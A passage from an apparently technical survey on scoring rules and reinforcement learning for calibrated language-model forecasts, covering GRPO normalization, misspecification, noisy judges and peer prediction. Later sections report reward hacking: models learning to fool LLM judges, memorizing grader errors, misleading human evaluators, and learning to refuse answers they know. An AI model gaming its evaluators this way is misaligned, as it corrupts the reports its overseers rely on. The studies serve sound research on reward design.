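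Ye and colleagues found the same effect in a much larger system. AlphaBet trains GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecasts each event on several dates before the outcome is known, and each time it can read only articles published by that date. Ye and colleagues trained versions with and without the division, using either the Brier or the log score as the reward. The table shows the results on later events. Brier loss here is summed over all possible outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

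| Reward in training | Brier loss, with division | Brier loss, without | Log score, with division | Log score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | −2.005 | −1.515 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | −2.127 | −1.542 |

The untrained model had a Brier loss of 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. Giving every option the same probability would have produced a loss of 0.771, slightly lower than that of the model trained on the log score with the division.

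Part of the difference in the first row comes from formatting. The model trained on the Brier score with the division gave 121 unusable forecasts out of 3,188, compared with 3 without the division. Each unusable forecast received the worst possible score, which accounts for roughly half of the gap in Brier loss. But in the second row, the two models gave about the same number of unusable forecasts, and the gap is just as large. When Ye and colleagues compared only usable forecasts, removing the division still significantly improved both scores, while the differences in accuracy were not significant. The models trained with the division were too confident, but about as good at picking the most likely outcome.

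Both log-score runs also used the floor of $\ln 0.001$, so the floor can't explain the difference between them. Ye and colleagues' confidence intervals cover variation between questions, but not between repeated training runs. Their formula assumes that every forecast in a group is based on the same evidence, but the model ran separate searches for each sampled attempt.

The best version of AlphaBet, trained for longer and without the division, reduced the Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. To explain the gain, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then had various models forecast from them. When both models read the same articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower. The trained model's choice of articles lowered the loss by only 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. Most of the improvement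 therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, the step that the division distorts.

### Clipping the policy update

PPO and GRPO also use a kind of clipping that doesn't change the reward. Training may update the model several times on each batch of sampled outputs, and clipping limits how much these updates can gain by changing an output's probability. For example, an update may gain nothing more once the probability has changed by 20% from its value when the batch was sampled. This stops a single batch from changing the policy too much.

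In principle, clipping can bias the updates, but Bereket and Leskovec found no sign that it biased the forecasts. On the artificial questions, they made ten updates per batch with a limit of either 20% or 0.1%. Without the division, the calibration error was 0.005 under both limits, compared with 0.002 for a single unclipped update. With the division, it was 0.239 in all three cases. All the gene-perturbation runs also used clipped updates, and only the one with the division was badly calibrated.

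## Models that cannot reach the truthful report

A strictly proper scoring rule gives the truthful report the best expected score, but different strictly proper rules can rank the other reports differently. This matters when an agent can't produce the truthful report. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and two forecasters report probabilities of 0.8 and 0.98. The table shows their expected scores under three strictly proper rules, with the better score under each rule in bold.

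| Report | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.100 | **−0.362** | 0.897 |
| 0.9 (truthful) | −0.090 | −0.325 | 0.906 |
| 0.98 | **−0.096** | −0.409 | **0.902** |

The report of 0.98 is closer to the truth and has the better Brier score, but 0.8 has the better log score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) proves that when two forecasts have errors of equal size, the log score favors the more cautious one and the spherical score favors the more confident one. The Brier score scores them equally. The log score can therefore rank a cautious forecast above an overconfident one that is somewhat more accurate. In this example, 0.8 has a better log score than any report above about 0.962.

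### Where a rule puts its weight

The rules disagree because they give different weights to the decisions that people base on forecasts. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) gives the example of a storm forecast. A fisherman who could lose his boat might stay in harbor whenever the chance of a storm is above 25%. A restaurant owner who would lose business by being understaffed might send workers home only when it is above 75%.

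A forecast harms a person with threshold $c$ only if it falls on the wrong side of $c$. If the true probability is $q$ and the costs of a false alarm and a missed storm add up to 1, the expected harm is the distance between $q$ and $c$. Any proper rule for yes-or-no events adds up these harms over all thresholds, with some weight $\nu(c)$ on each. Compared with the truth, a report of $p$ therefore loses

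$$\int_q^p (c-q)\,\nu(c)\,dc$$

The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2, which makes the loss $(p-q)^2$. The log score's weight at threshold $c$ is $1/(c(1-c))$, about 8 at 0.85 and 21 at 0.95. A report of 0.98 misleads people with thresholds between 0.9 and 0.98, where the log score's weight is high. The spherical score puts most weight on thresholds near 0.5.

### When the ranking depends on the rule

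Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives three conditions under which all proper rules must rank two forecasters in the same order:

- One forecaster knows everything that the other knows.
- Neither has errors from estimating a model on limited data.
- Each uses a correct model, so that each reports the true probability given what they know.

The better-informed forecaster then wins under every proper rule, because extra information never lowers an honest forecaster's expected score. If any of the conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the rule.

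The choice of score can change which forecaster ranks higher even if both are honest and make no mistakes. In one of Patton's examples, two forecasters predict the expected value of a quantity that depends on two independent influences. One forecaster sees an influence that moves the quantity up or down by 1 with equal probability. The other sees an influence that occurs only 5% of the time but lowers the quantity by 5. Among scores that elicit the mean, those that put enough extra weight on low values favor the forecaster who sees the rare influence, and those that put enough on high values favor the other.

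The same thing happened with real forecasts of US inflation. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff beat a panel of professional forecasters, who beat a survey of consumers. The order changed when Patton used other scores that also elicit the mean but penalize overprediction or underprediction more heavily.

Some imperfect forecasts beat others under every suitable score. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) derives conditions under which this happens, even if the two forecasters have different information and make errors. But a developer can't assume that two language models meet these conditions.

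### Choosing a reward for a limited model

The choice of scoring rule also affects what a model learns when the model can't express the probability that its information supports, a problem statisticians call misspecification. A lack of information doesn't have this effect by itself. If a model can't distinguish questions that it has a 30% chance of answering correctly from equally common questions on which its chance is 90%, every strictly proper rule makes 0.6 its best report for both.

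Patton illustrates this with a quantity whose expected value is $x^2$ and a model that can only fit a straight line. If $x$ is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1, the best line under squared error is $2x$. Under two other scores that also elicit the mean, the best lines are $0.75 + x$ and $-3 + 4x$. Each line fits best where its score puts the most weight, so the flatter line is closer to the truth at $x = -1$ and the steeper one is exactly right at $x = 3$.

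In a simulation by Elliott and colleagues, the true log odds of an event are $-0.5x + 0.2x^3$, but the model can only represent log odds proportional to $x$. With a million data points, the best-fitting coefficient is 0.60 under the log score and 0.51 under the Brier score. At $x = 2$, the true probability is 65%, but the log-trained model predicts 77% and the Brier-trained model predicts 73%. If the event is a storm, the restaurant owner with a threshold of 75% wrongly sends workers home when using the log-trained model, but not when using the Brier-trained one. For some thresholds, the two models lead to different decisions on about 15% of inputs.

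A developer who can't expect a model to reach the truthful report should therefore choose a reward that puts its weight on the thresholds at which people will act. For example, if users need to know whether a risk is above 5%, a rule with more weight near 0.05 will direct more of the model's limited capacity there. Patton similarly recommends telling forecasters which score they will face, because asking for "the probability" or "the mean" leaves the target unclear.

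Matching the training reward to the evaluation doesn't always help. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, fitted simple models to simulated financial returns using several scores, some of which reward accuracy about extreme values. When a model's average could vary, training on a score reliably gave the best results on that score. When they fixed the average at zero, the model couldn't shift toward the extremes, and this advantage was no longer reliable. Patton adds that with limited data, training on a different score from the one used for evaluation can produce better forecasts if its estimates are less noisy.

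*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) argues for always including the log score when comparing forecasts. If the truth is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and two forecasts have the right center but standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the log score ranks the wide forecast higher, the continuous ranked probability score ranks the narrow one higher, and the spherical score ranks them equally. Du objects that the continuous ranked probability score can rank a forecast that gave the actual outcome no probability above one that gave it a lot, which the log score never does. This is a good reason to report the log score in an evaluation but a weaker reason to train on it, because its heavy weight on extreme thresholds may not match what users need and its unbounded penalty can reward deliberate wrong answers.

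### Which way a limited model errs

The weights also determine whether a model loses more expected reward by overstating its confidence or by understating it. Tan and colleagues built two families of rewards for an answer with a stated confidence, called Overconfidence-$k$ and Underconfidence-$k$. Differentiating their formulas gives weights proportional to $1/(1+kc)$ for the first family and $1/(1+k(1-c))$ for the second. Overconfidence-$k$ puts more weight on low thresholds, so a model loses less by overstating its confidence than by understating it by the same amount. Underconfidence-$k$ does the reverse. The table shows the expected reward a model loses by stating 0.4 or 0.8 when its chance of being right is 0.6.

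| Reward | Loss from stating 0.4 | Loss from stating 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.028 | **0.020** |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | **0.043** | 0.065 |
| Brier-log hybrid | **0.038** | 0.077 |

If the model could state only 0.4 or 0.8 as its confidence, it would do best by stating 0.8 under Overconfidence-4 and 0.4 under Underconfidence-4. All of these rewards except correctness alone are strictly proper, so under them the model would do best by stating 0.6 if it could.

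Tan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model choosing from a list of allowed confidences does best by reporting one of the two nearest to the truth. If it can state any whole percentage, its best report is less than one percentage point from the truth. Larger errors must come from the model's limited capacity or its training.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, and measured bias as accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative number means overconfidence. The results mostly followed the order in the table. Models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, and overconfidence tended to decrease from there to the Brier-log hybrid. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on difficult math problems, where many badly formatted answers distorted the accuracy figures.

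The order predicts relative bias better than absolute bias. On BigMath, another set of math problems, Qwen 2.5 3B was well calibrated under both the correctness plus Brier and hybrid rewards, although the hybrid penalizes overconfidence more. One plausible explanation is that the models began training overconfident, and the rewards with weaker penalties for overconfidence corrected less of it. The main experiments don't vary model capacity separately from the reward, so they don't show how much of the bias came from limits on what the models could represent.

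### A missing part of the gradient

A training method can also lead a model away from a truthful report it is able to make. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does this for uncertain events. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, found a different problem that arises when the reward scores the same probability the model uses to choose its answer.

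Yuan's model assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question, and training samples an option $a$ with that probability, $p_a$. A natural way to reward calibration is to treat $p_a$ as a forecast of whether $a$ is right, and to use its Brier score plus 1 as the reward $R(a)$. The expected reward is $\sum_a p_a R(a)$. Since $R(a)$ also depends on $p_a$, its gradient has two parts:

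$$\sum_a R(a)\,\nabla p_a + \sum_a p_a\,\nabla R(a)$$

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, treats the reward as a fixed number supplied from outside, so it computes only the first part. The table shows the effect on a three-option question where the average reward is 0.81.

| Option | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Wrong, fairly likely | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
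| Wrong, unlikely | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

The unlikely wrong option gets the highest reward, because a probability of 0.1 is a good forecast for something false. The right option gets the lowest reward, so the update makes it less likely. For the right option's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability, REINFORCE computes a gradient of −0.03 and leaves out a term of +0.19. The full gradient, +0.16, would make the right option more likely.

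Yuan proves that under the Brier or the log score, a wrong option never earns less than the right one, and the expected update never raises the right option's logit. With only two options, both earn the same reward and the update is zero.

Yuan tested the Brier version on a model built from Qwen3-0.6B. In a single run, its accuracy at rating the sentiment of movie reviews on an ordered scale fell from 63.6% to 11.1%, well below chance. On Yelp reviews it fell from 50.5% to 4.4%. Accuracy at classifying users' requests fell only from 95.6% to 94.8%.

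Several changes prevent the collapse. A developer can use the score as an ordinary loss and differentiate through the probability, which is possible because the model outputs it directly. Another option is to keep REINFORCE but set the reward to $r_a - p_a$, where $r_a$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The part that REINFORCE computes is then

$$\sum_a (r_a-p_a)\,\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\sum_a (r_a-p_a)^2$$

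which improves the Brier score summed over all the options. Both methods kept accuracy on the movie reviews at about 62%, as did REINFORCE with a reward for correctness alone.

The problem doesn't affect rewards for a confidence that the model states separately in words, as in RLCR. Properness alone doesn't determine whether the problem occurs. Adding a point for a right answer leaves the Brier score proper and guarantees that the right option in Yuan's setting earns at least as much as any wrong one.

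### Reports that training never tries

Even with a correct gradient, training uses only the reports the model samples. If a model states a confidence of 0.95 in every attempt, training never compares 0.95 with 0.6, even when 0.6 is the truthful report.

Yuan simulated drawing four answers to each multiple-choice question and found that all four were identical on 63.7% of questions, so those questions produced no update. The model had already completed supervised training and was usually confident. Drawing more samples per question would help only if the model gives the alternatives a reasonable probability.

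Adding random choices is a more direct remedy. In another experiment, Yuan had the model classify 9,942 messages from a bank's customers and recorded only whether each chosen answer was right. Yuan drew 90% of the choices from the model's own probabilities and 10% uniformly at random from the options. Of the 2,593 wrong choices, 1,514 were not the model's most probable option, and Yuan attributes a little over half of these to the random draws. These draws gave the model evidence against options it would otherwise have chosen less often. Random sampling is easy with ten options, but it is much less likely to produce a sensible answer in free text.

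### Does a trained system respond to incentives?

Tan and colleagues assume that the model's objective is to maximize its reward, and they predict its behavior from the reward's optimum. They were partly correct, in that accuracy fell most on hard questions, as predicted.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner challenged this way of thinking in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the dispositions a system gains from training need not include a desire for reward. For example, a model trained with RLCR might learn to lower its confidence when a paragraph is missing, without representing the Brier score or caring about it. Turner's argument concerns what to expect by default and does not rule out a reward-seeking system.

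Predictions based on the optimum and on the update rule often agree, but they can differ when training doesn't lead toward the optimum. In Yuan's experiment, the expected reward is highest when the model gives the right option a probability of 1, yet accuracy collapsed. The update rule explains the collapse, whereas a prediction based on the optimum alone would have been wrong.

The optimum is still useful as a warning, because a loophole that one training run misses may turn up in another, as the log score's did. A developer needs to study the optimum to learn which behaviors the reward favors, and the update rule to learn which of them training is likely to reach.

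None of these experiments shows whether a model seeks reward. A model that gives wrong answers to earn more reward would look the same during training as one that gives them out of habit, but the two could behave differently once scoring stops. A reward-seeking model would have no reason to stay calibrated if it could tell that nobody was scoring it, whereas a habit could persist in situations similar enough to those in training.

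### Calibration in unfamiliar domains

Calibration only partly carries over to new domains. RLCR's calibration error was much higher on unfamiliar datasets than on HotpotQA, though still well below the untrained model's.

Yuan found a similar gap with supervised training. The model learned to classify requests and movie reviews. Its calibration error was about 0.01 on new requests but as high as 0.22 on four unfamiliar tasks (news topics, Yelp ratings, emotions and banking requests). Yuan then adjusted the model with a temperature, a single number that makes all its probabilities more or less extreme. A temperature chosen on the familiar requests left an average error of 0.121 on the unfamiliar tasks.

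Further training with proper scores didn't improve on the temperature-adjusted supervised model. Yuan compared four methods that train only on whether sampled answers were right, two of them based on proper scores. Before any temperature adjustment of their own, all four had higher average errors on the unfamiliar tasks than the adjusted supervised model. When each method had its own temperature, the best only matched that model.

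Feedback from the new domain helped much more. On the banking messages, choosing the temperature from 500 recorded outcomes reduced the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.023. On the emotion task, 5,000 outcomes reduced it from 0.251 to 0.024. Changing the temperature hardly affects which answers get the highest confidence, so it can't fix a model that gives high confidence to the wrong ones. Training the banking model on 5,000 outcomes, with the Brier score as the loss, gave a similar calibration error of 0.025 and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 93.1%. Yuan simulated the feedback in these comparisons from known right answers, so it contained no errors.

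## Scoring against a noisy or biased evaluator

A proof that a score is strictly proper assumes that the principal scores each forecast against the actual outcome. For many questions, the principal has only the verdict of a person or language model that is sometimes wrong. A strictly proper score then elicits the probability that this judge will say yes, which can differ from the probability that the claim is true.

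Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If an agent believes that a claim is true with probability $q$, it expects the judge to accept the claim with probability

$$r = 0.9q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.6q$$

The score depends only on the report and the verdict, so the agent's best report is $r$. An agent with a belief of 0.5 does best by reporting 0.6, which has an expected Brier score of −0.24, compared with −0.25 for the honest report of 0.5. An agent certain that a claim is false should report 0.3, and one certain that it is true should report 0.9. Only an agent with a belief of 0.75 does best by reporting its belief.

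The judge's errors can also affect which answer a model should give. Under RLCR, the correctness-plus-Brier reward, the expected reward for an answer becomes $r^2$ instead of $q^2$. If the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right, $r$ rises with $q$, and the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. But it has less to gain from being right, because a certainly right answer earns 0.81 on average and a certainly wrong one 0.09, instead of 1 and 0.

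### Random errors at a known rate

If the judge errs at random and the principal knows how often, the principal can correct the score. Let $e_1$ be the chance that the judge rejects a true claim (0.1 in the example) and $e_0$ the chance that it accepts a false one (0.3). The principal wants a new score $\varphi$ whose average over the judge's errors equals the original score $S$, whether the claim is true or false:

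$$(1-e_1)\,\varphi(p,1) + e_1\,\varphi(p,0) = S(p,1)$$
$$e_0\,\varphi(p,1) + (1-e_0)\,\varphi(p,0) = S(p,0)$$

Here $\varphi(p,1)$ is the score for a report of $p$ if the judge accepts the claim, and $\varphi(p,0)$ is the score if it rejects the claim. Solving the two equations gives the surrogate scoring rule of Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*:

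$$\varphi(p,1) = \frac{(1-e_0)\,S(p,1) - e_1\,S(p,0)}{1-e_1-e_0}, \qquad \varphi(p,0) = \frac{(1-e_1)\,S(p,0) - e_0\,S(p,1)}{1-e_1-e_0}$$

The table shows the scores for a report of 0.8.

| Verdict | Brier score | Surrogate score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Reject | −0.64 | −0.94 |

If the claim is true, the judge accepts it 90% of the time, and the average surrogate score is $0.9 \times 0.06 - 0.1 \times 0.94 = -0.04$. If it is false, the average is $0.3 \times 0.06 - 0.7 \times 0.94 = -0.64$. These are the Brier scores a perfect judge would give, so the honest report is again the only report with the best expected score. In effect, the rule converts the acceptance probability $r$ back into the belief $(r - 0.3)/0.6$.

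The surrogate score can be higher than the original score's maximum, and capping it brings back the incentive to misreport. If the principal caps it at 0, the best possible Brier score, the optimal report for an agent facing this judge is always between about 0.37 and 0.73.

The correction also makes the score noisier. The gap between the scores for acceptance and rejection is $1/(1-e_1-e_0)$ times as large as before, so the variance is

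$$\frac{r(1-r)\,\big(S(p,1)-S(p,0)\big)^2}{(1-e_1-e_0)^2}$$

As the judge approaches chance, the denominator approaches zero. The table shows the effect under the Brier score for an agent that believes and reports 0.8. The last column is the number of forecasts the principal must average to match the precision of one forecast scored by a perfect judge.

| True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Standard deviation of one score | Forecasts needed |
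|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.24 | 1 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.41 | 3 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.49 | 39 |
| 55% | 45% | 2.99 | 156 |
| 51% | 49% | 15.0 | 3,906 |

A surrogate score can be strictly proper but too noisy to train on, because a policy gradient compares only a few sampled outputs at a time.

The judge's errors also have to be unpredictable to the agent. If a judge gives the same answer the same verdict every time, a model that sees a question repeatedly can learn which wrong answers the judge accepts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this with a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, because the model had memorized individual errors.

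### Estimating the error rates

A principal who doesn't know the error rates can estimate them by having people label some of the answers that the judge has graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this to measure a system's accuracy. If the judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of the system's answers, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - e_0}{1 - e_1 - e_0}$$

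The surrogate rule performs this same conversion. For the judge in the example, the uncorrected pass rate overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when true accuracy is above 75%.

Lee and colleagues calculate that, for this judge and a pass rate of 30%, a 95% confidence interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 labels, even with unlimited answers for the judge to grade. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. The method removed most of the bias in the win rates estimated by GPT-4.1-mini, but the intervals were still 0.18 to 0.27 wide on average.

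If people can label answers, the principal could instead estimate accuracy from their labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, this would have been more precise than correcting any of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined. In the limit of many labels, correcting a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers makes better use of the labels only if the judge is correct at least 85% of the time. But a training reward requires a verdict on every sampled output, so human labels alone are rarely practical for training.

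The correction works even if right answers are more common in the labeled set than in the test set. But the judge's error rates must be the same in both.

### Errors that depend on the question or the system

Suppose half of the questions are about arithmetic and half about law, with right answers equally common in both. The judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones in arithmetic, but 85% and 55% in law. The averages are again 90% and 30%, so a principal who pools the questions will use the same correction as before. If an agent's belief is 0.5, the acceptance probability is 0.5 in arithmetic and 0.7 in law, so the agent's best reports under the surrogate rule are 0.33 and 0.67. The principal can fix this by estimating error rates for each subject, but only after noticing that the subjects differ.

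A judge's error rates can also differ between two systems that answer the same questions. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a company that uses a judge to decide whether to release a new version of its product. The old version is right 63% of the time and the new one 65%. The judge accepts 90% of the old version's right answers but only 87% of the new version's, and it accepts 5% of wrong answers from either. The old version's pass rate is therefore 58.55% and the new one's is 58.30%, so an improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of 0.25. Grading more answers with the same judge would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. To estimate or limit the bias, the company needs human labels for answers from both versions. The same problem can arise when training a model, because the judge's error rates on early outputs may not hold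 for later ones.

Yue and Vance show how a model can learn a general rule from a grader's errors about one subject. In 814 training runs, they trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and abstaining earned 0.5. A model therefore does best by answering when the grader is more than 50% likely to accept the answer, regardless of how likely the answer is to be right.

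One of Yue and Vance's judges, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted so many wrong answers at its default setting that the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance made it stricter, so that it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B's 750 training questions included some about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama gave 12 right answers to these, and the stricter judge rejected 11 of them. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former states' capitals that it had known, none of which were in the training set, but still named nearly all of the present-day ones. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

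To check that these few verdicts were the cause, they set the grader's verdicts on the 12 answers by hand and changed nothing else. With a grader that accepted about as many answers as the true answer key, Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when all 12 verdicts were "accept" and 90% when all were "reject". The incentives don't fully explain the refusals, because Llama had learned to avoid the whole category, refusing even most of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

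The problem was not visible in the overall figures. Models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections that made them abstain equally often. Using several judges didn't help, because they tended to reject the same answers. When trained with a majority vote of five judges, the two models still refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals. Yue and Vance recommend checking, before training, which kinds of right answers the judge rejects.

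### Answers that cause the error

The judge's errors are hardest to correct when the agent can cause them. Suppose a model discovers a false claim that the judge accepts 95% of the time. Under RLCR, this claim earns an average reward of about 0.90, while a claim that the model knows to be true earns 0.81. The surrogate correction makes the problem worse. It raises the reward for the true claim to 1 but the reward for the false claim to about 1.17, because the principal still assumes that the judge accepts only 30% of false claims.

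No other fixed correction can remove the model's incentive to fool the judge. The principal sees only the report and the verdict, so any correction just sets two rewards for each report, one for acceptance and one for rejection. If the judge accepts a false claim as often as a true one, the same report earns the same expected reward for both. If the judge accepts the false claim more often and acceptance earns a higher reward than rejection, the false claim has the higher expected reward. Measuring the error rates again during training would give the principal a better estimate of average accuracy, but the incentive would remain.

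Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, observed this in a model trained on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school-level math problems and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. To leave room for errors, Zhou had the model answer without first reasoning at length. On 1,319 new problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8% over the two rounds, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

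A correction based on the judge's original error rates would not have detected this. The formula used by Lee and colleagues, applied to Zhou's figures, gives the correct accuracy of 21% before training but over 90% afterwards.

The judge's verdicts caused the inflation. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the answer key, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by 3 points. Judges not used in training also accepted more of the model's wrong answers after training than before. Gemma-3-12B's acceptance rate for these answers rose from 76% to 92%, and the larger Qwen3-14B's rose from 57% to 77%. Training with three judges from different developers and requiring all three to accept an answer didn't help. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

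The pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, because those are the only answers a judge can wrongly accept. When Zhou let the models reason before answering, their initial accuracy was 76–88%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. The result also depended partly on chance. In three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy, and in the other two it didn't rise.

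Whether a model learns to exploit a judge's flaw depends partly on chance, because the model has to produce an error before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this with a judge built to accept any answer that lacked the required box around the final result. In one run, the model began to exploit the flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A model that had not been primed to leave out the box did so only 5 times in 76,800 samples and never exploited the flaw. The paper also found that a measure of exposure taken before training predicted which errors models would exploit much better than the judge's overall accuracy. Judge quality still matters, since *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, among judges from the same family, models tended to exploit the weaker ones faster.

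Human judges have the same weakness. Zhou cites a 2025 paper in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating them.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou greatly reduced the problem by making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. On a set of 128 problems, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. A convincing explanation no longer helps, because the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake.

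In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and the reward depended on whether the two answers matched. Over three training runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The change prevented the model from fooling the judge, but the model's accuracy at math stayed roughly the same.

Having the judge commit to a solution first works only if the judge can solve the problem and the principal can compare the two answers exactly. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these math problems when it could reason, but small models do much worse on programming. When Zhou used judges to choose among 16 programs for each task, this method reduced the 8B judge's gap between pass rate and accuracy from 38 to 23 points. For the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

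### Calibrated judges as rewards

A judge can also give the probability that an answer is correct instead of a yes or no, and that probability can serve as the reward. If the probabilities are calibrated, the average reward equals the model's accuracy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a model this way, using a judge built on a 27B model that reads the problem and the answer. They average the judge's probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust it with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labeled answers from other models.

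They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 math problems for 100 steps, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 other problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same 27B model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training with the calibrated judge worked about as well as training with the answer key. The judge's calibration error on the model's own answers during training was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge, and its average reward never rose above the model's true accuracy. But the difference in final accuracy between the models trained with the two judges was within the noise, so the experiment doesn't show that better calibration produced a better model.

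The judge was less well calibrated on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another copy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the model usually got wrong, with a reward that also gave partial credit for correct early steps. On average, the judge gave answers a 0.28 probability of being right, but only 17% were. The trained model scored 74.1% on MATH500, which was not statistically significantly different from the 75.3% scored by a model trained on the same problems with the answer key. The judge was also overconfident about code, where only 74% of the answers it rated above 0.9 were right. Fitting the adjustment to 100 labeled code answers reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

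Agnihotri and Kapoor tested each reward in a single run, on math only, with a judge about 15 times the size of the model. Their own company, FuturixAI, developed the judge. They saw no sign that the model had learned to exploit the judge's errors, but calibration doesn't rule this out. If 80% of the answers that a judge rates at 0.8 are right, a model that learns to produce only the wrong 20% still receives a reward of 0.8 for each.

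A judge's calibration isn't enough to elicit honest confidence either. If 40% of a model's answers are right, a judge that gives every answer a probability of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated. If the principal scores the model's stated confidence against that judge's probabilities, the model does best by always stating 0.4, even for answers it can reliably identify as right. Agnihotri and Kapoor didn't ask their model to state a confidence, so their results don't show whether their judge would have elicited an honest one.

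## Scoring reports against other reports

To correct a faulty judge's verdicts, the principal needs some right answers from which to estimate the judge's error rates. For some questions, such as how good a product is, the principal has none. In peer prediction, the principal instead asks several agents about the same thing and pays each one according to how well its report helps predict another agent's report.

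Paying for simple agreement doesn't work. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A rater has a good experience with it 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low, so 65% of all experiences are good. Suppose Ann has a bad one. Her probability that the quality is high falls to $0.15 \times 0.5/0.35 \approx 0.21$, and the chance that the next rater, Bob, has a good experience is

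$$0.21 \times 0.85 + 0.79 \times 0.45 \approx 0.54$$

Bob is still more likely to report "good" than "bad". If the principal paid Ann for matching his report, she would do best to report "good" too.

### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues have the principal do this calculation and treat Ann's report as a forecast of Bob's. A report of "bad" becomes a 54% forecast that Bob will report "good", and a report of "good" becomes a 71% forecast. The principal then applies a strictly proper scoring rule to the forecast, with Bob's report as the outcome. The table shows Ann's log scores, assuming Bob is honest.

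| Ann's report | Bob reports "good" | Bob reports "bad" | Expected after a good experience | Expected after a bad experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | −0.34 | −1.24 | **−0.60** | −0.76 |
| "Bad" | −0.62 | −0.77 | −0.67 | **−0.69** |

If Bob is honest, honesty is Ann's best response because her honest report produces the forecast she believes. The same is true of Bob if Ann is honest, so honest reporting by both is a Nash equilibrium. The only requirement on the signals is that different experiences lead to different forecasts.

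The incentive to try the product is small. A rater who reports "good" without trying it expects a score of −0.656, and an honest rater who tries it expects −0.632. If trying the product is as bad for her as losing 1 point, the principal has to multiply the scores by about 42 to make trying it worthwhile.

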